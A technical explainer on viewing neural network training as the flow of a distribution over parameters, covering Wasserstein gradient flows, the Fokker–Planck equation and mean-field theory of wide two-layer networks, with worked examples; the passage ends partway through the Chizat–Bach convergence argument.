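# Neural Network Training as the Flow of a Distribution over Parameters: What This Explains and What It Does Not

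## What it means to say that training moves a distribution

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and training changes them until the function fits some data. Training is usually described by following one set of parameter values as it changes. Another description, with roots in the physics of gases and diffusing particles, follows a distribution over parameter values and tracks how its density changes over time. This density obeys a transport equation, as the density of a drifting fluid does. In idealised cases, the distribution also moves by steepest descent, which means it reduces some objective as fast as possible for the distance it moves.

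Mathematicians have used this description to prove that, under certain conditions, very wide two-layer networks reach the lowest possible loss, and others have used it to define a temperature and a free energy for training. It is harder to say how much of the description applies to networks trained in practice, because that depends on which of several different claims is meant.

### From gradient descent to gradient flow

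The loss L(θ) measures how badly the network with weight vector θ fits the data. Its gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent steps the other way:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L(θₖ)

The number η is the learning rate. Calculating the exact gradient over millions of examples at every step takes too much compute, so practitioners estimate it from a small random sample, called a minibatch. This method is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The estimate matches the exact gradient on average, but random errors at each step make the path jitter, so two runs of the same program with different random seeds end at different weights.

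Now make the learning rate smaller and take proportionally more steps. It helps to measure time by s, the sum of the learning rates used so far (the intrinsic time), so that a hundred steps at η = 0.01 take the weights from s = 0 to s = 1. As η goes to zero the minibatch errors average out and the path approaches the solution of

dθ/ds = −∇L(θ)

which is gradient flow. Along it the loss changes at the rate −|∇L|², so it never rises. Gradient descent itself has no such guarantee. In the one-dimensional bowl L = θ²/2, a step of size 0.1 multiplies θ by 0.9 and the flow multiplies it by 0.905 over the same time, which is close enough. A step of size 2.5 multiplies θ by −1.5, and the weight runs away.

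Santambrogio (2016), in *{Euclidean, Metric, and Wasserstein} Gradient Flows*, an introductory survey, sets out another way to cut the flow into steps. Choose the next point by minimising

L(θ) + |θ − θₖ|² / (2η)

over all θ. Setting the derivative to zero gives θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L(θₖ₊₁), which is gradient descent with the gradient taken at the point of arrival. Each step is now a small optimisation problem of its own, so nobody trains large networks this way, but the loss cannot go up. The recipe, known as a minimising-movement scheme, also needs nothing except an objective and a distance. That makes it usable in places where a gradient has no obvious meaning, and the space of probability distributions is one of them.

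### Neurons in one network, or weights over many runs

The phrase "distribution over parameters" has two meanings in this literature, and the two distributions obey different equations.

The neuron distribution lives inside a single network. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, write the output of a network with N neurons as an average,

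ŷ(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ σ(x; θᵢ)

where θᵢ holds the parameters of neuron i and σ(x; θᵢ) is that neuron's contribution for input x. Shuffling the neurons leaves the output unchanged, so only the spread of the N parameter vectors matters. In one of their experiments the inputs have 40 dimensions and the network has 800 neurons with 40 weights each. A single training run then gives a cloud of 800 points in a 40-dimensional space.

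The run distribution treats the whole weight vector as one point. For that same network, the point has 32,000 dimensions, and each training run contributes a single sample. Okanohara (2026), in *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I*, takes the distribution to cover the configurations that can arise when the initialisation, data order and other sources of randomness vary, and adds that it does not represent anyone's degree of belief. In practice, one can train several networks from different starting points and use the disagreement among their outputs to estimate uncertainty, as *Lecture notes* (2026) points out in discussing such ensembles.

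Neurons interact and runs do not. Mei and colleagues expand the expected squared error of the network and get

R = constant + (2/N) Σᵢ V(θᵢ) + (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ U(θᵢ, θⱼ)

Here V depends on how well one neuron's contribution correlates with the target, and U depends on how similarly two neurons respond to the same inputs. Because of U, each neuron's gradient depends on the parameters of all the others.

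Suppose a network's output is the average of N numbers θᵢ, one per neuron, the target is zero, and the loss is half the squared output. With the usual rescaling of time by N, every neuron moves with velocity −m, where m is the current average. If the neurons start with mean 2 and variance 1, the whole distribution shifts towards zero without changing shape, so its variance stays at 1. If half the neurons start at +2 and half at −2, none of them moves because the average is already zero, although either half alone would move towards zero.

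In separate training runs, each with a single weight θ and the loss θ²/2, the weight moves toward zero from +2 or −2 regardless of what happens in the other runs. If some runs start at +2 and the rest at −2, their distribution at any later time is therefore the mixture, in the same proportions, of the distributions each group would have on its own. This is what it means for the equation for the distribution of runs to be linear. The equation for the distribution of neurons is nonlinear because the velocity depends on that distribution. *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (Peyré, 2025) covers both cases with one formula, an energy that sums k(x, y) over pairs of particles. The particles move independently if k depends only on x; otherwise, each particle's motion depends on the rest.

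The neuron distribution is a cloud of 800 points, so replacing it with a smooth density requires a limit theorem, which the next section covers. The run distribution needs no such limit, although nobody sees more than a few samples of it.

### The continuity equation

Take either distribution, write ρ(θ, s) for its density at time s, and suppose that a point at θ moves with velocity v(θ, s). On a line, the mass between a and b can change only through the two ends. It enters at a at the rate ρv and leaves at b at the rate ρv, each evaluated at its own end. Shrinking the interval, and doing the same in every direction at once, gives the continuity equation:

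∂ρ/∂s + ∇·(ρv) = 0

Probability mass moves along the velocity field, and none of it appears or disappears on the way.

Peyré stresses that infinitely many velocity fields satisfy the equation for the same changing density, because one can add any field w with ∇·(ρw) = 0. For example, a round Gaussian cloud looks the same after a rotation about its centre, so adding a swirl around the centre does not affect the density. Among all the fields that produce a given evolution of the density, the one with the smallest average squared speed is the gradient of some function.

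### How far apart two distributions are

Steepest descent depends on the choice of distance, since "steepest" means the largest drop in the objective per unit of distance moved. Santambrogio and Peyré both note that the ordinary heat equation is steepest descent for two unrelated objectives, each under a different distance between densities. The first distance is the squared difference of the densities' values integrated over space, and the second is the distance used here.

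That distance is the Wasserstein distance W2. Pair every bit of mass in ρ₀ with a destination in ρ₁, average the squared displacement, pick the pairing that makes the average least, and take the square root:

W2(ρ₀, ρ₁)² = min E|X − Y|²

The minimum is over all joint distributions in which X has distribution ρ₀ and Y has distribution ρ₁. If each distribution is concentrated at a single point, W2 is the distance between the two points.

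For Gaussians on a line there is a closed form. If X has mean m₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and Y has m₁ and σ₁, then

E(X − Y)² = (m₀ − m₁)² + σ₀² + σ₁² − 2 cov(X, Y)

The covariance can be at most σ₀σ₁, and stretching X into Y attains that value, so

W2² = (m₀ − m₁)² + (σ₀ − σ₁)²

In other words, one-dimensional Gaussians under W2 are points in a half-plane with coordinates m and σ and the ordinary straight-line distance between them.

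A result of Benamou and Brenier, which Peyré also covers, relates W2 to the continuity equation. Among all flows that carry ρ₀ to ρ₁ in one unit of time, the smallest possible integral over time of the average squared speed is W2². W2 therefore measures the effort of moving mass, so it suits a description of training in which weights move continuously.

### First variation and Wasserstein gradient flow

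Let F be an objective that assigns a number to each distribution. Its first variation, written δF/δρ, is the function of θ that gives the change in F when a little mass is added at θ. Formally, for a small change εχ with total mass zero,

F(ρ + εχ) ≈ F(ρ) + ε ∫ (δF/δρ) dχ

An additive constant in δF/δρ makes no difference, because χ sums to zero. Three cases cover most of what follows:

| Objective F(ρ) | First variation at θ |
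|---|---|
| Average loss, ∫ L dρ | L(θ) |
| Negative entropy, ∫ ρ log ρ | log ρ(θ) + 1 |
| Squared error of a wide two-layer network | 2V(θ) + 2 ∫ U(θ, θ′) dρ(θ′) |

The average loss leads to a linear equation because its first variation does not contain ρ. The first variation of the network's error does contain ρ, and this dependence is again the interaction between neurons.

Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, derive the direction of steepest descent in a couple of lines. Insert the continuity equation into the rate of change of F and integrate by parts:

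dF/ds = ∫ ρ ∇(δF/δρ) · v dθ

For a given average squared speed, this is most negative when v points against ∇(δF/δρ). Setting

v = −∇(δF/δρ)

defines the Wasserstein gradient flow of F, and F then falls at the rate ∫ ρ |v|² dθ. It stops falling only when the mass stops moving. With time measured by the sum of the step sizes, the equation that Mei and colleagues derive for the neuron distribution has exactly this form, with the network's error as F.

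### Adding noise: the Fokker–Planck equation

Gradient flow has no randomness after the start, and SGD does. The common repair is the SDE approximation, which replaces SGD by a stochastic differential equation, a differential equation with a random term, whose updates have the same mean and covariance. In the version that *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) gives, the drift is −∇L and the noise has covariance ηΣ(θ) per unit of time, where Σ(θ) is the covariance of the minibatch gradient at θ. If one pretends that this noise has the same strength everywhere and in every direction, it simplifies to

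dθ = −∇L ds + √(2T) dW

where W is standard Brownian motion and T is a constant temperature. With η = 0.01 and a gradient variance of 20 in each direction, T is 0.1. Real minibatch noise departs from this in several ways, which the section on gradient noise describes.

A stochastic equation of this sort describes one jittery run. The matching statement about the distribution is the Fokker–Planck equation,

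∂ρ/∂s = ∇·(ρ∇L) + TΔρ

in which the first term carries mass downhill and the second spreads it out. Each run is random, but, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) emphasises, the evolution of the distribution is deterministic. One can even write it without a noise term. Since Δρ = ∇·(ρ∇ log ρ), the equation is a continuity equation with velocity

v = −∇(L + T log ρ)

No individual run follows this field, which is one of many that produce the right density. The field replaces the random jitter in the runs with a steady push away from regions of high density.

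The expression in brackets is, up to a constant, a first variation. The objective behind it is the free energy, the expected loss minus temperature times entropy:

F(ρ) = E[L] − T H(ρ), with H(ρ) = −∫ ρ log ρ dθ

Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto (1998) showed in *The Variational Formulation of the Fokker-Planck Equation* that the Fokker–Planck equation is the Wasserstein gradient flow of free energy. Physicists already knew that free energy falls along solutions of the equation, and that under suitable growth conditions on L, solutions converge to the Gibbs distribution, proportional to e^(−L/T), which minimises free energy. The paper added that solutions follow the path of steepest descent in the Wasserstein metric at every instant.

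To give that statement a precise meaning they went back to minimising movements, an idea with an older history in ordinary and abstract metric spaces that *Metric gradient flows and variational principles* (2026) traces. From the current distribution ρₖ, choose ρₖ₊₁ to minimise

½ W2(ρₖ, ρ)² + h F(ρ)

over all densities with finite variance, where h is the time step. They proved that each step has exactly one solution, and that as h goes to zero the sequence converges to the solution of the Fokker–Planck equation. The theorem asks that L be smooth and non-negative and that its gradient grow no faster than a multiple of L + 1. It does not ask for a convex loss, nor even that an equilibrium exist.

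### A Gaussian in a bowl

All of these objects can be computed by hand in one case. Let there be a single weight with loss L = θ²/2, let the temperature stay at T = 0.1, and let the runs start from N(2, 1), the Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1. Each run obeys

dθ = −θ ds + √0.2 dW

Averaging removes the noise term and leaves dm/ds = −m for the mean. For the variance V, the pull of the bowl contributes −2V and the noise contributes 2T, so dV/ds = −2V + 0.2. The solutions are

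m(s) = 2e^(−s) and V(s) = 0.1 + 0.9e^(−2s)

The distribution stays Gaussian throughout, because the drift is linear in θ and the noise is Gaussian.

| s | Mean | Variance | Expected loss | Entropy | Free energy | W2 to the final distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.42 | 2.36 | 2.11 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
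| ∞ | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0 |

The expected loss never reaches zero, because noise keeps the runs spread around the minimum. From this starting point, entropy also falls. That alone would raise the free energy, but the drop in expected loss more than offsets the increase.

At the start, the velocity field is v = −0.9θ − 0.2, so mass at θ = 0, the bottom of the bowl, moves left at speed 0.2. The loss is flat there, so the motion comes from the density, which is higher on the right, where most of the runs still are.

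The minimising-movement scheme gives nearly the same numbers. For a fixed mean and variance the expected loss is fixed, and the Gaussian has both the largest entropy and the smallest W2 distance from the Gaussian ρₖ. The search over all densities therefore shrinks to a search over m and σ:

½(m − mₖ)² + ½(σ − σₖ)² + h(½m² + ½σ² − T log σ)

Setting the derivatives with respect to m and σ to zero gives (m − mₖ)/h = −m and (σ − σₖ)/h = −σ + T/σ. As h approaches zero, these become the equations for the mean and the variance above. With h = 0.1, the first step from N(2, 1) gives a mean of 1.818 and a standard deviation of 0.919, compared with exact values of 1.810 and 0.915 at s = 0.1.

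### Three claims of rising strength

People who say that training moves a distribution may be asserting any of the following.

1. **The transport claim.** The distribution changes by moving probability mass along a velocity field.
2. **The gradient claim.** That velocity is minus the gradient of an objective's first variation.
3. **The fixed-objective claim.** The objective stays the same for the whole of training.

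The Gaussian in its bowl satisfies all three. Actual training may not, and the later sections test it against each of them.

The transport claim holds for nearly every smooth process, so it cannot explain why training works. Santambrogio states a theorem, due to Ambrosio, Gigli and Savaré, that any path of distributions whose W2 speed is finite in a suitable averaged sense satisfies a continuity equation for some velocity field. This includes the distribution of weights that wander at random, and of weights trained on the wrong loss. The claim does exclude jumps. For example, resetting a tenth of the runs to fresh random weights all at once moves mass instantly from one place to another, which no finite velocity can do. Mei and colleagues note that as long as the distribution occupies two separate regions with nothing in between, the share of mass in each region cannot change. For a distribution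 over neurons, this can block a path to a better network even when the error is a convex function of the distribution.

The claim that the distribution follows a gradient looks much stronger, but it can also be made trivially true. For any single observed path, the velocity field of least effort is a gradient, so one can always construct a time-varying objective that fits the path afterwards. The claim has content only if the objective is specified beforehand, from the loss and the noise, and the same rule predicts the motion from every starting distribution. The claim can then be false. For example, adding a swirl to descent on a bowl-shaped loss with two weights makes each point rotate about the origin as it falls in. A round cloud of points centred on the origin shrinks just as it would without the swirl, but an off-centre cloud spirals inwards. No objective built from the distribution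 alone can produce this motion, because a spiralling field is not a gradient. Minibatch noise whose strength varies from place to place can introduce this kind of circulation.

The claim that the objective is fixed rules out some motions that a changing objective allows. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning Part II* (Okanohara, 2026) describes a distribution that slides a unit distance in one direction and then slides back, without changing shape. Mass is conserved, and the velocity at each instant is the same everywhere, so it is the gradient of a linear function. An objective whose slope reverses halfway can therefore produce the whole motion, but a fixed objective cannot. Under a Wasserstein gradient flow, a fixed objective decreases whenever mass moves, so its value would have to be lower when the distribution returned to its starting point, even though the same distribution must have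 the same value.

The objective seldom stays fixed during training. Okanohara counts learning-rate schedules, curricula (training on easier examples first) and adaptive regularisation as external driving, meaning a change in the objective or noise level imposed from outside the dynamics. Jordan and colleagues note that a modified version of their scheme still converges when the temperature depends on time, so the gradient claim can hold even when the fixed-objective claim fails. In the bowl, cutting the temperature from 0.1 to 0.01 after the runs have settled raises the free energy from about 0.023 to 0.047 before any run has moved.

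## The distribution of neurons in a very wide two-layer network

A two-layer network feeds its input to a row of neurons and averages their responses. In the general form that Mei and colleagues use, neuron i has a vector of input weights wᵢ, an offset bᵢ and an output weight aᵢ, and it contributes

σ(x; θᵢ) = aᵢ h(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

where h is a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, and θᵢ collects the neuron's D adjustable numbers. If the input has d coordinates, D is d + 2. Training moves N such points at once. In 2018 four groups showed that when N is large, the cloud of points follows an equation that contains neither N nor the random seed.

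### From squared error to a velocity

The equation starts from the expansion of the error into V and U. To derive that expansion, write out the squared error on a random example:

(y − ŷ)² = y² − 2yŷ + ŷ²

Substitute the average over neurons for ŷ and take the expectation over the data. The first term becomes E[y²], which is the error of a network that always outputs zero. The second becomes (2/N) Σᵢ V(θᵢ), with

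V(θ) = −E[y σ(x; θ)]

Squaring an average of N terms produces N² products, so the third becomes (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ U(θᵢ, θⱼ), with

U(θ, θ′) = E[σ(x; θ) σ(x; θ′)]

U is large and positive for two neurons that respond alike, so it penalises redundancy, and negative for two neurons that tend to cancel. The neurons are like particles in a gas, with V as an external potential and U as the interaction between pairs.

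Since only the neuron distribution ρ matters, the error becomes

R(ρ) = E[y²] + 2 ∫ V dρ + ∬ U dρ dρ

This formula also applies when ρ is a smooth density, which no finite network can have. Allowing such densities improves accuracy very little. Mei and colleagues prove that the best network with N neurons comes within K/N of the lowest value of R(ρ), where K is an upper bound on the average of U(θ, θ) under the best distribution. If we draw N neurons at random from that distribution, the products of two different neurons have the right average, so on average the extra error comes only from the N of the N² products that pair a neuron with itself. The result does not guarantee that training will find the best network.

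Stochastic gradient descent takes one example (xₖ, yₖ) at each step and moves every neuron by

θᵢ ← θᵢ + 2ε (yₖ − ŷ(xₖ)) ∇σ(xₖ; θᵢ)

where ε is the step size and the gradient is with respect to θᵢ. Averaged over the choice of example, the move is −2ε∇Ψ(θᵢ; ρ), with

Ψ(θ; ρ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ′) dρ(θ′)

This is half the first variation of R. Putting the average velocity −2∇Ψ into the continuity equation, with s as the sum of the step sizes, gives

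∂ρ/∂s = 2 ∇·(ρ ∇Ψ(θ; ρ))

This is the mean-field equation. The name comes from physics, where a particle responds to the field that the other particles create together. Each neuron likewise responds to the average influence of all the neurons.

The gradient of R with respect to a single θᵢ carries a factor of 1/N, because each neuron contributes only 1/N of the network's average. The update above omits this factor, because with it the neurons would move less in a fixed number of steps as the network widened. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, keep the factor and take N steps per unit of time, which leads to the same limit. Multiplying the network's average by √N leads instead to lazy training, in which the weights stay close to where they started (Fang, Dong and Zhang, 2020, *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks*).

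### A finite network already follows the flow

Suppose for a moment that the gradient is exact and time is continuous. Then the mean-field equation holds for any number of neurons, even five. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, show this in a few lines. Take any smooth function χ(θ) and average it over the neurons. As they move, the average changes at the rate

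(1/N) Σᵢ ∇χ(θᵢ) · dθᵢ/ds = −2 ∫ ∇χ · ∇Ψ dρ

If this holds for every χ, it is the weak form of the continuity equation, which makes sense even for a distribution made of N separate spikes. The derivation uses no approximation. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden point out that the infinite-width equation is the same one with a different starting distribution.

The motion is also steepest descent in the Wasserstein distance. If the N neurons each move a little, the cheapest way to match the old cloud with the new one is to pair each neuron with itself. The squared distance between the two clouds is then

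W2² = (1/N) Σᵢ |Δθᵢ|²

which is the ordinary squared distance between the two full weight vectors, divided by N. Rescaling a distance by a constant changes the speed of steepest descent and leaves its path alone. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, make this precise. Under mild smoothness conditions, the cloud of a finite network follows a Wasserstein gradient flow in the full technical sense, and from a given starting cloud there is only one. Neurons at the same place have the same velocity, so a spike never spreads out.

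For exact gradients and continuous time, describing the training of a two-layer network as a Wasserstein gradient flow is therefore a restatement of ordinary gradient flow, and on its own it adds no new information about the network. The description applies equally to narrow networks that train badly and wide ones that train well, so any explanation of why width helps has to come from the infinite-width limit.

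### What infinite width adds

The limit replaces the spikes with a smooth density and removes the dependence on the seed. A linear network that Peyré analyses shows both effects, and with one input and one output the solution takes only a few lines. Give each neuron an input weight u and an output weight v, so that it contributes v·u·x, and let the target be x itself, with E[x²] = 1. If c is the average of uv over the neurons, the network outputs c·x and its error is (1 − c)². Here V = −uv and U = uv·u′v′, and a neuron at (u, v) moves with velocity

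2(1 − c) · (v, u)

The velocity is linear in u and v, so a Gaussian distribution stays Gaussian. If u and v start out independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, c rises from 0 to 1. The common variance p of u and v satisfies p² − c² = 1 throughout, so p rises from 1 to √2. The distribution ends up elliptical, with variance 2.41 along the diagonal u = v and 0.41 perpendicular to it.

If we draw 800 neurons from the same starting distribution, their initial average of uv will typically differ from zero by about 0.035. The exact amount varies with the seed, so each network follows a slightly different path. As N grows, these differences shrink, and in the limit every seed gives the same ellipse.

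Smoothness also makes it possible to use symmetry. If the data look the same after any rotation, a smooth distribution of weight vectors can have the same symmetry, and the flow preserves it. A finite set of neurons cannot have this symmetry unless every weight is zero, because rotating the set moves its points. With this symmetry, the distribution of a 40-dimensional weight vector reduces to the distribution of its length, so the mean-field equation has one dimension instead of 40.

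In *Gaussian mixture layers for neural networks*, Chewi, Rigollet and Yan (2025) tried training a continuous distribution of neurons directly. They restricted the distribution to a mixture of at most 20 Gaussians and trained their means and spreads. On MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, the mixture reached a test error of about 2.8%, comparable to that of an ordinary two-layer network with 1,000 neurons. However, the two trained in markedly different ways. Restricting the distribution to a family changes the directions in which it can move, and therefore the path of steepest descent.

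### When stochastic gradient descent tracks the equation

Real training takes finite steps and sees random examples, so the mean-field equation can only be an approximation to it. Mei and colleagues prove that the approximation holds up to any fixed training time under three main conditions:

- Training makes one pass over the data, so it never uses an example twice.
- The number of neurons N is much larger than D, the number of parameters per neuron.
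- The step size ε is much smaller than 1/D.

Under the first condition, every step estimates the gradient of the error on fresh data. R is therefore the error we want to make small, and there is no fixed training set to overfit. Mei and colleagues defend this condition by noting that large-scale training uses each example only a few times.

The other two conditions come from the proof, which pairs each neuron with an imaginary copy that starts at the same place. The real neuron's motion depends on the other N − 1 neurons and the random examples, while the copy moves through the field of the infinite-width distribution. The copies never influence one another, so they stay independent, and the proof must show that each neuron stays close to its copy.

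The finite network differs from the smooth density because of two kinds of error. The random examples contribute an error of order √(εD), ignoring logarithms. Adding neurons does not reduce this error, because each step uses the same example for every neuron, so the step size ε must be small. Using N neurons in place of a smooth density contributes an error of order √(D/N), which is why the network must be wide. A displaced neuron then exerts a slightly wrong force on the others, so errors can compound, and the bound on the error grows exponentially with training time.

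Neurons that start independent remain nearly independent, a property called propagation of chaos. Each neuron influences all the others, but its influence is only of order 1/N.

The theorem also has technical conditions that exclude many ordinary networks. Each neuron's contribution must be bounded, as must the labels and the gradients of V and U, and the gradients must not change too abruptly. The first condition rules out neurons with trainable output weights, which can grow without limit, and neurons with the popular ReLU activation, max(0, z). Mei and colleagues simulated a network that doesn't meet this condition, with 800 neurons and 320 input dimensions. The equation still reproduced its error curve, including long flat stretches, for about the first million steps.

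### Three more papers in May 2018

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos remove the requirement that the gradients be bounded, and their neurons have trainable output weights. They assume that the activation is bounded and twice differentiable, that the data have finite fourth moments, and that the starting weights do not have heavy tails. In exchange, their theorem gives no rate. It shows that the neuron distribution converges to the solution of the equation as N grows, but not how large N must be for a given accuracy.

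They also trained networks on MNIST with 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 neurons and plotted histograms of the weights leading out of the hidden layer. The histograms for the three largest networks were nearly identical. This is good evidence that a limiting distribution exists for real images. It is weaker evidence for the equation, because they compared networks of different widths with each other and not with a solution of the equation. The networks also ended in a softmax, which turns outputs into class probabilities, whereas the theorem covers a squared error.

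Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden then studied the gap between a finite network and its limit, and found that the random fluctuations in the network's output shrink like 1/√N. They acknowledge that their arguments are formal calculations in the style of physics, and they expect full proofs to be achievable.

Chizat and Bach allow any smooth convex loss, including the logistic loss common in classification, and non-differentiable penalties on the weights. Their framework also covers problems outside neural networks, such as locating sharp spikes in a blurred signal. They prove that if the starting clouds approach a distribution ρ₀ in Wasserstein distance as N grows, then the later clouds approach the Wasserstein gradient flow that starts from ρ₀. This limit theorem assumes exact gradients and continuous time, so it does not cover stochastic gradient descent, which the other three papers treat. Chizat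 and Bach used the limit mostly as a step towards a theorem on when training reaches the lowest possible loss.

### A convex loss that can still trap neurons

In the space of distributions the loss has a very convenient shape. The network's output is linear in ρ, since mixing two populations of neurons mixes their outputs in the same proportions, and the squared error is convex in the output. So for any distribution ρ and any better one ρ*,

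R((1 − λ)ρ + λρ*) ≤ (1 − λ) R(ρ) + λ R(ρ*)

The right-hand side is below R(ρ) for any λ above zero, so a method that could mix distributions freely would never get stuck. The error as a function of the N individual neurons, however, can have many bad local minima.

Gradient descent cannot blend distributions. Blending in a share λ of ρ* means removing that share of the neurons from their current positions and recreating them elsewhere, and a transport equation does not allow such jumps. Each neuron moves only in the direction that lowers Ψ from its current position.

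The flow stops when ∇Ψ is zero at every point where there are neurons, but a distribution minimises R when all those points are global minima of Ψ. The flow can therefore stop even though Ψ is lower in some region that contains no neurons.

A toy objective makes this concrete. Let each point have a fixed cost

f(θ) = (θ² − 1)² + 0.3θ

and let F(ρ) be its average under ρ. F is linear in ρ, hence convex. The cost has two wells with a barrier between them:

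| | θ | Cost f(θ) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower well | −1.04 | −0.31 |
| Top of the barrier | 0.08 | 1.01 |
| Higher well | 0.96 | 0.29 |

If all the mass starts between θ = 0.5 and θ = 1.5, it moves to 0.96 and stops there, with F at 0.29. Transferring a share p of the mass to the lower well in a single jump would reduce F by 0.6p, however small p is, so the resting point is not a local minimum with respect to blending. To reach the lower well by continuous motion, the same mass would first have to climb to a cost of 1.01.

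A wider starting distribution helps only partly. If the mass starts as a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, about 47% of it lies to the right of the barrier and stays there, and F ends near −0.02 when it could have reached −0.31. So a convex objective and a starting distribution that covers the whole space do not, in general, guarantee that F reaches its minimum.

The toy model leaves out the interaction between neurons. In a network, the landscape Ψ changes as neurons move, because once some of them have fitted part of the target, less of it remains for the others to fit. A well that traps neurons early in training may vanish later. Chizat and Bach use the network's additional structure and a suitable initialization to rule out bad resting points.

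### The 2018 test with two Gaussian classes

Mei and colleagues tested the equation on a problem simple enough that they could solve the equation. Each input has d = 40 coordinates, all Gaussian with mean 0. The standard deviation is 1.8 for one class and 0.2 for the other. Because both classes are centred at the origin, no flat boundary can separate them, and the network has to respond to the length of the input vector.

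The network had N = 800 neurons, and each neuron's only parameters were a vector w of 40 input weights. The activation was −2.5 for inputs below 0.5, 7.5 for inputs above 1.5, and linear in between. The initial weight vectors were random Gaussians with lengths near 0.8. The single training run took ten million steps of size 10⁻⁶, each on a fresh example.

Since the data have no preferred direction, the theory needs only the distribution of the length of w. Mei and colleagues plotted histograms of the 800 lengths after a thousand, four million and ten million steps, and the solution of the equation matched them closely. The lengths had not gathered around one value by the end, so the equation had to predict the shape of their distribution as well as its centre. No constants were fitted to the run, since the data, the activation, the starting weights and the step size determine everything in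 the equation.

The solution of the equation is itself a simulation of particles, which limits what the match can show. They took the input dimension to be infinite, which gives explicit formulas for V and U, and represented the distribution of lengths by 400 points that moved under the exact average force. They then pooled 100 such simulations. Unlike the network, this simulation uses no random examples, has infinitely many input dimensions, and tracks only the lengths of the weight vectors, so their directions cannot drift. The close match shows that these differences, along with the network's finite width, had little effect in this problem.

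That is more than the theorem guarantees here. Its error bound contains a factor e^(CT) with an unspecified constant C, and this run lasted T = 10, so the factor would be about 22,000 even if C were 1.

The test provides much less evidence about data without such symmetry. A grid with ten points along each of 40 axes has 10⁴⁰ points, so nobody could have solved the full equation on it and compared the solution with the network. Mei and colleagues also chose the task for convenience, and they call their examples unrealistic.

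A companion experiment is harder to dismiss because it tested a failure predicted in advance. A network whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every input, so it cannot classify anything. Mei and colleagues used their equation to work out which kind of activation would make this state stable, so that neurons starting close enough to zero would return to it. They found that the activation had to curve downwards at zero, and chose one that dips from −2.5 to −4 before rising to 7.5.

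They then trained 800 neurons on 320-dimensional inputs from two Gaussian starting distributions, one four times as wide as the other. The error fell to a low value from one start but stayed high from the other. The equation tracked both runs, although N was only two and a half times D. The failed run's loss was convex in the neuron distribution, and its Gaussian start gave every region of weight space some probability.

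## When the flow reaches the lowest possible loss

Even with a convex loss, a neuron stuck in the wrong well cannot jump to a better one. Chizat and Bach found that the output weight provides a way around this problem. A neuron with output weight 10 contributes as much as ten identical neurons with output weight 1, so a few well-placed neurons can replace the contribution of many badly placed ones without any neuron crossing a barrier.

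### One neuron in a thousand

Suppose the input x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is max(0, −x), which is 0 at x = 1 and 1 at x = −1. The network averages 1,000 ReLU neurons, each contributing a·max(0, wx), and every output weight a starts at zero.

Suppose first that every input weight w is positive. All the neurons output zero at x = −1, so they get no gradient from this example, which the network gets wrong. The network already outputs the correct value at x = 1, so that example gives no gradient either. The parameters therefore don't change, and the error stays at 0.5 however many such neurons we add.

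If one of the thousand neurons instead starts with w = −1, it responds at x = −1, so its output weight starts to grow. This strengthens the gradient on its input weight, and as the input weight grows, the output weight grows faster. The network's output at x = −1 reaches one half at about s = 4.1 and then approaches 1. This neuron ends with a and |w| both near 32, and their product of 1,000 cancels the factor of 1/1,000 in the average. The other 999 neurons never move. With one such neuron in a million, the output reaches one half at about s = 7.6, so rarity delays learning only a little here, but with no such neuron the network never learns the output at x = −1.

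### The theorem of Chizat and Bach

For the squared error, and with the offset counted among the input weights w, the first variation at a neuron (a, w) is a·g(w), where

g(w) = 2E[(ŷ(x) − y) h(w·x)]

and h is the activation. The neuron therefore moves according to

da/ds = −g(w) and dw/ds = −a∇g(w)

The theorem has four main premises:

1. The loss is a smooth convex function of the network's output.
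2. Each neuron's contribution is homogeneous. For ReLU, multiplying all of a neuron's weights by λ > 0 multiplies its contribution by λ². For a bounded activation such as the sigmoid, multiplying the output weight alone by λ multiplies the contribution by λ.
3. The starting distribution leaves no gaps. ReLU neurons must point in every direction, which a sphere of neurons around the origin achieves. Sigmoid neurons must have input weights everywhere, and their output weights may all be zero.
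4. The neuron distribution converges in W2 to some limit.

The conclusion is that the limit has the lowest loss of any distribution.

To see why, suppose the limit is not a minimum. Its neurons are at rest, so da/ds = 0 and hence g(w) = 0 for each of them. The first variation, and not only its gradient, is then zero wherever there are neurons. This rules out what happened in the double-well example, where mass rested at a value of 0.29 while a lower well was empty. A neuron with an adjustable output weight could not stay there, because its output weight would keep changing.

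If such a resting distribution is not a minimum of a convex loss, the first variation must be negative somewhere else. Chizat and Bach choose a region where it is negative, with a boundary where the velocity points inwards, so neurons inside cannot leave. Inside the region, a² grows at the positive rate −2a·g(w), and for ReLU neurons the length of the whole weight vector grows at least exponentially. A distribution does not converge in W2 when a fixed share of its mass goes to infinity, so this contradicts the fourth premise.

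The argument works only if some neurons are in the region late in training, when the distribution is already close to the bad limit. Whether they are there depends on the starting distribution. The flow is continuous and keeps the origin fixed, so it can stretch and dent a sphere of ReLU neurons around the origin but cannot tear it. At any later time, a ray from the origin in any direction still meets the sphere.

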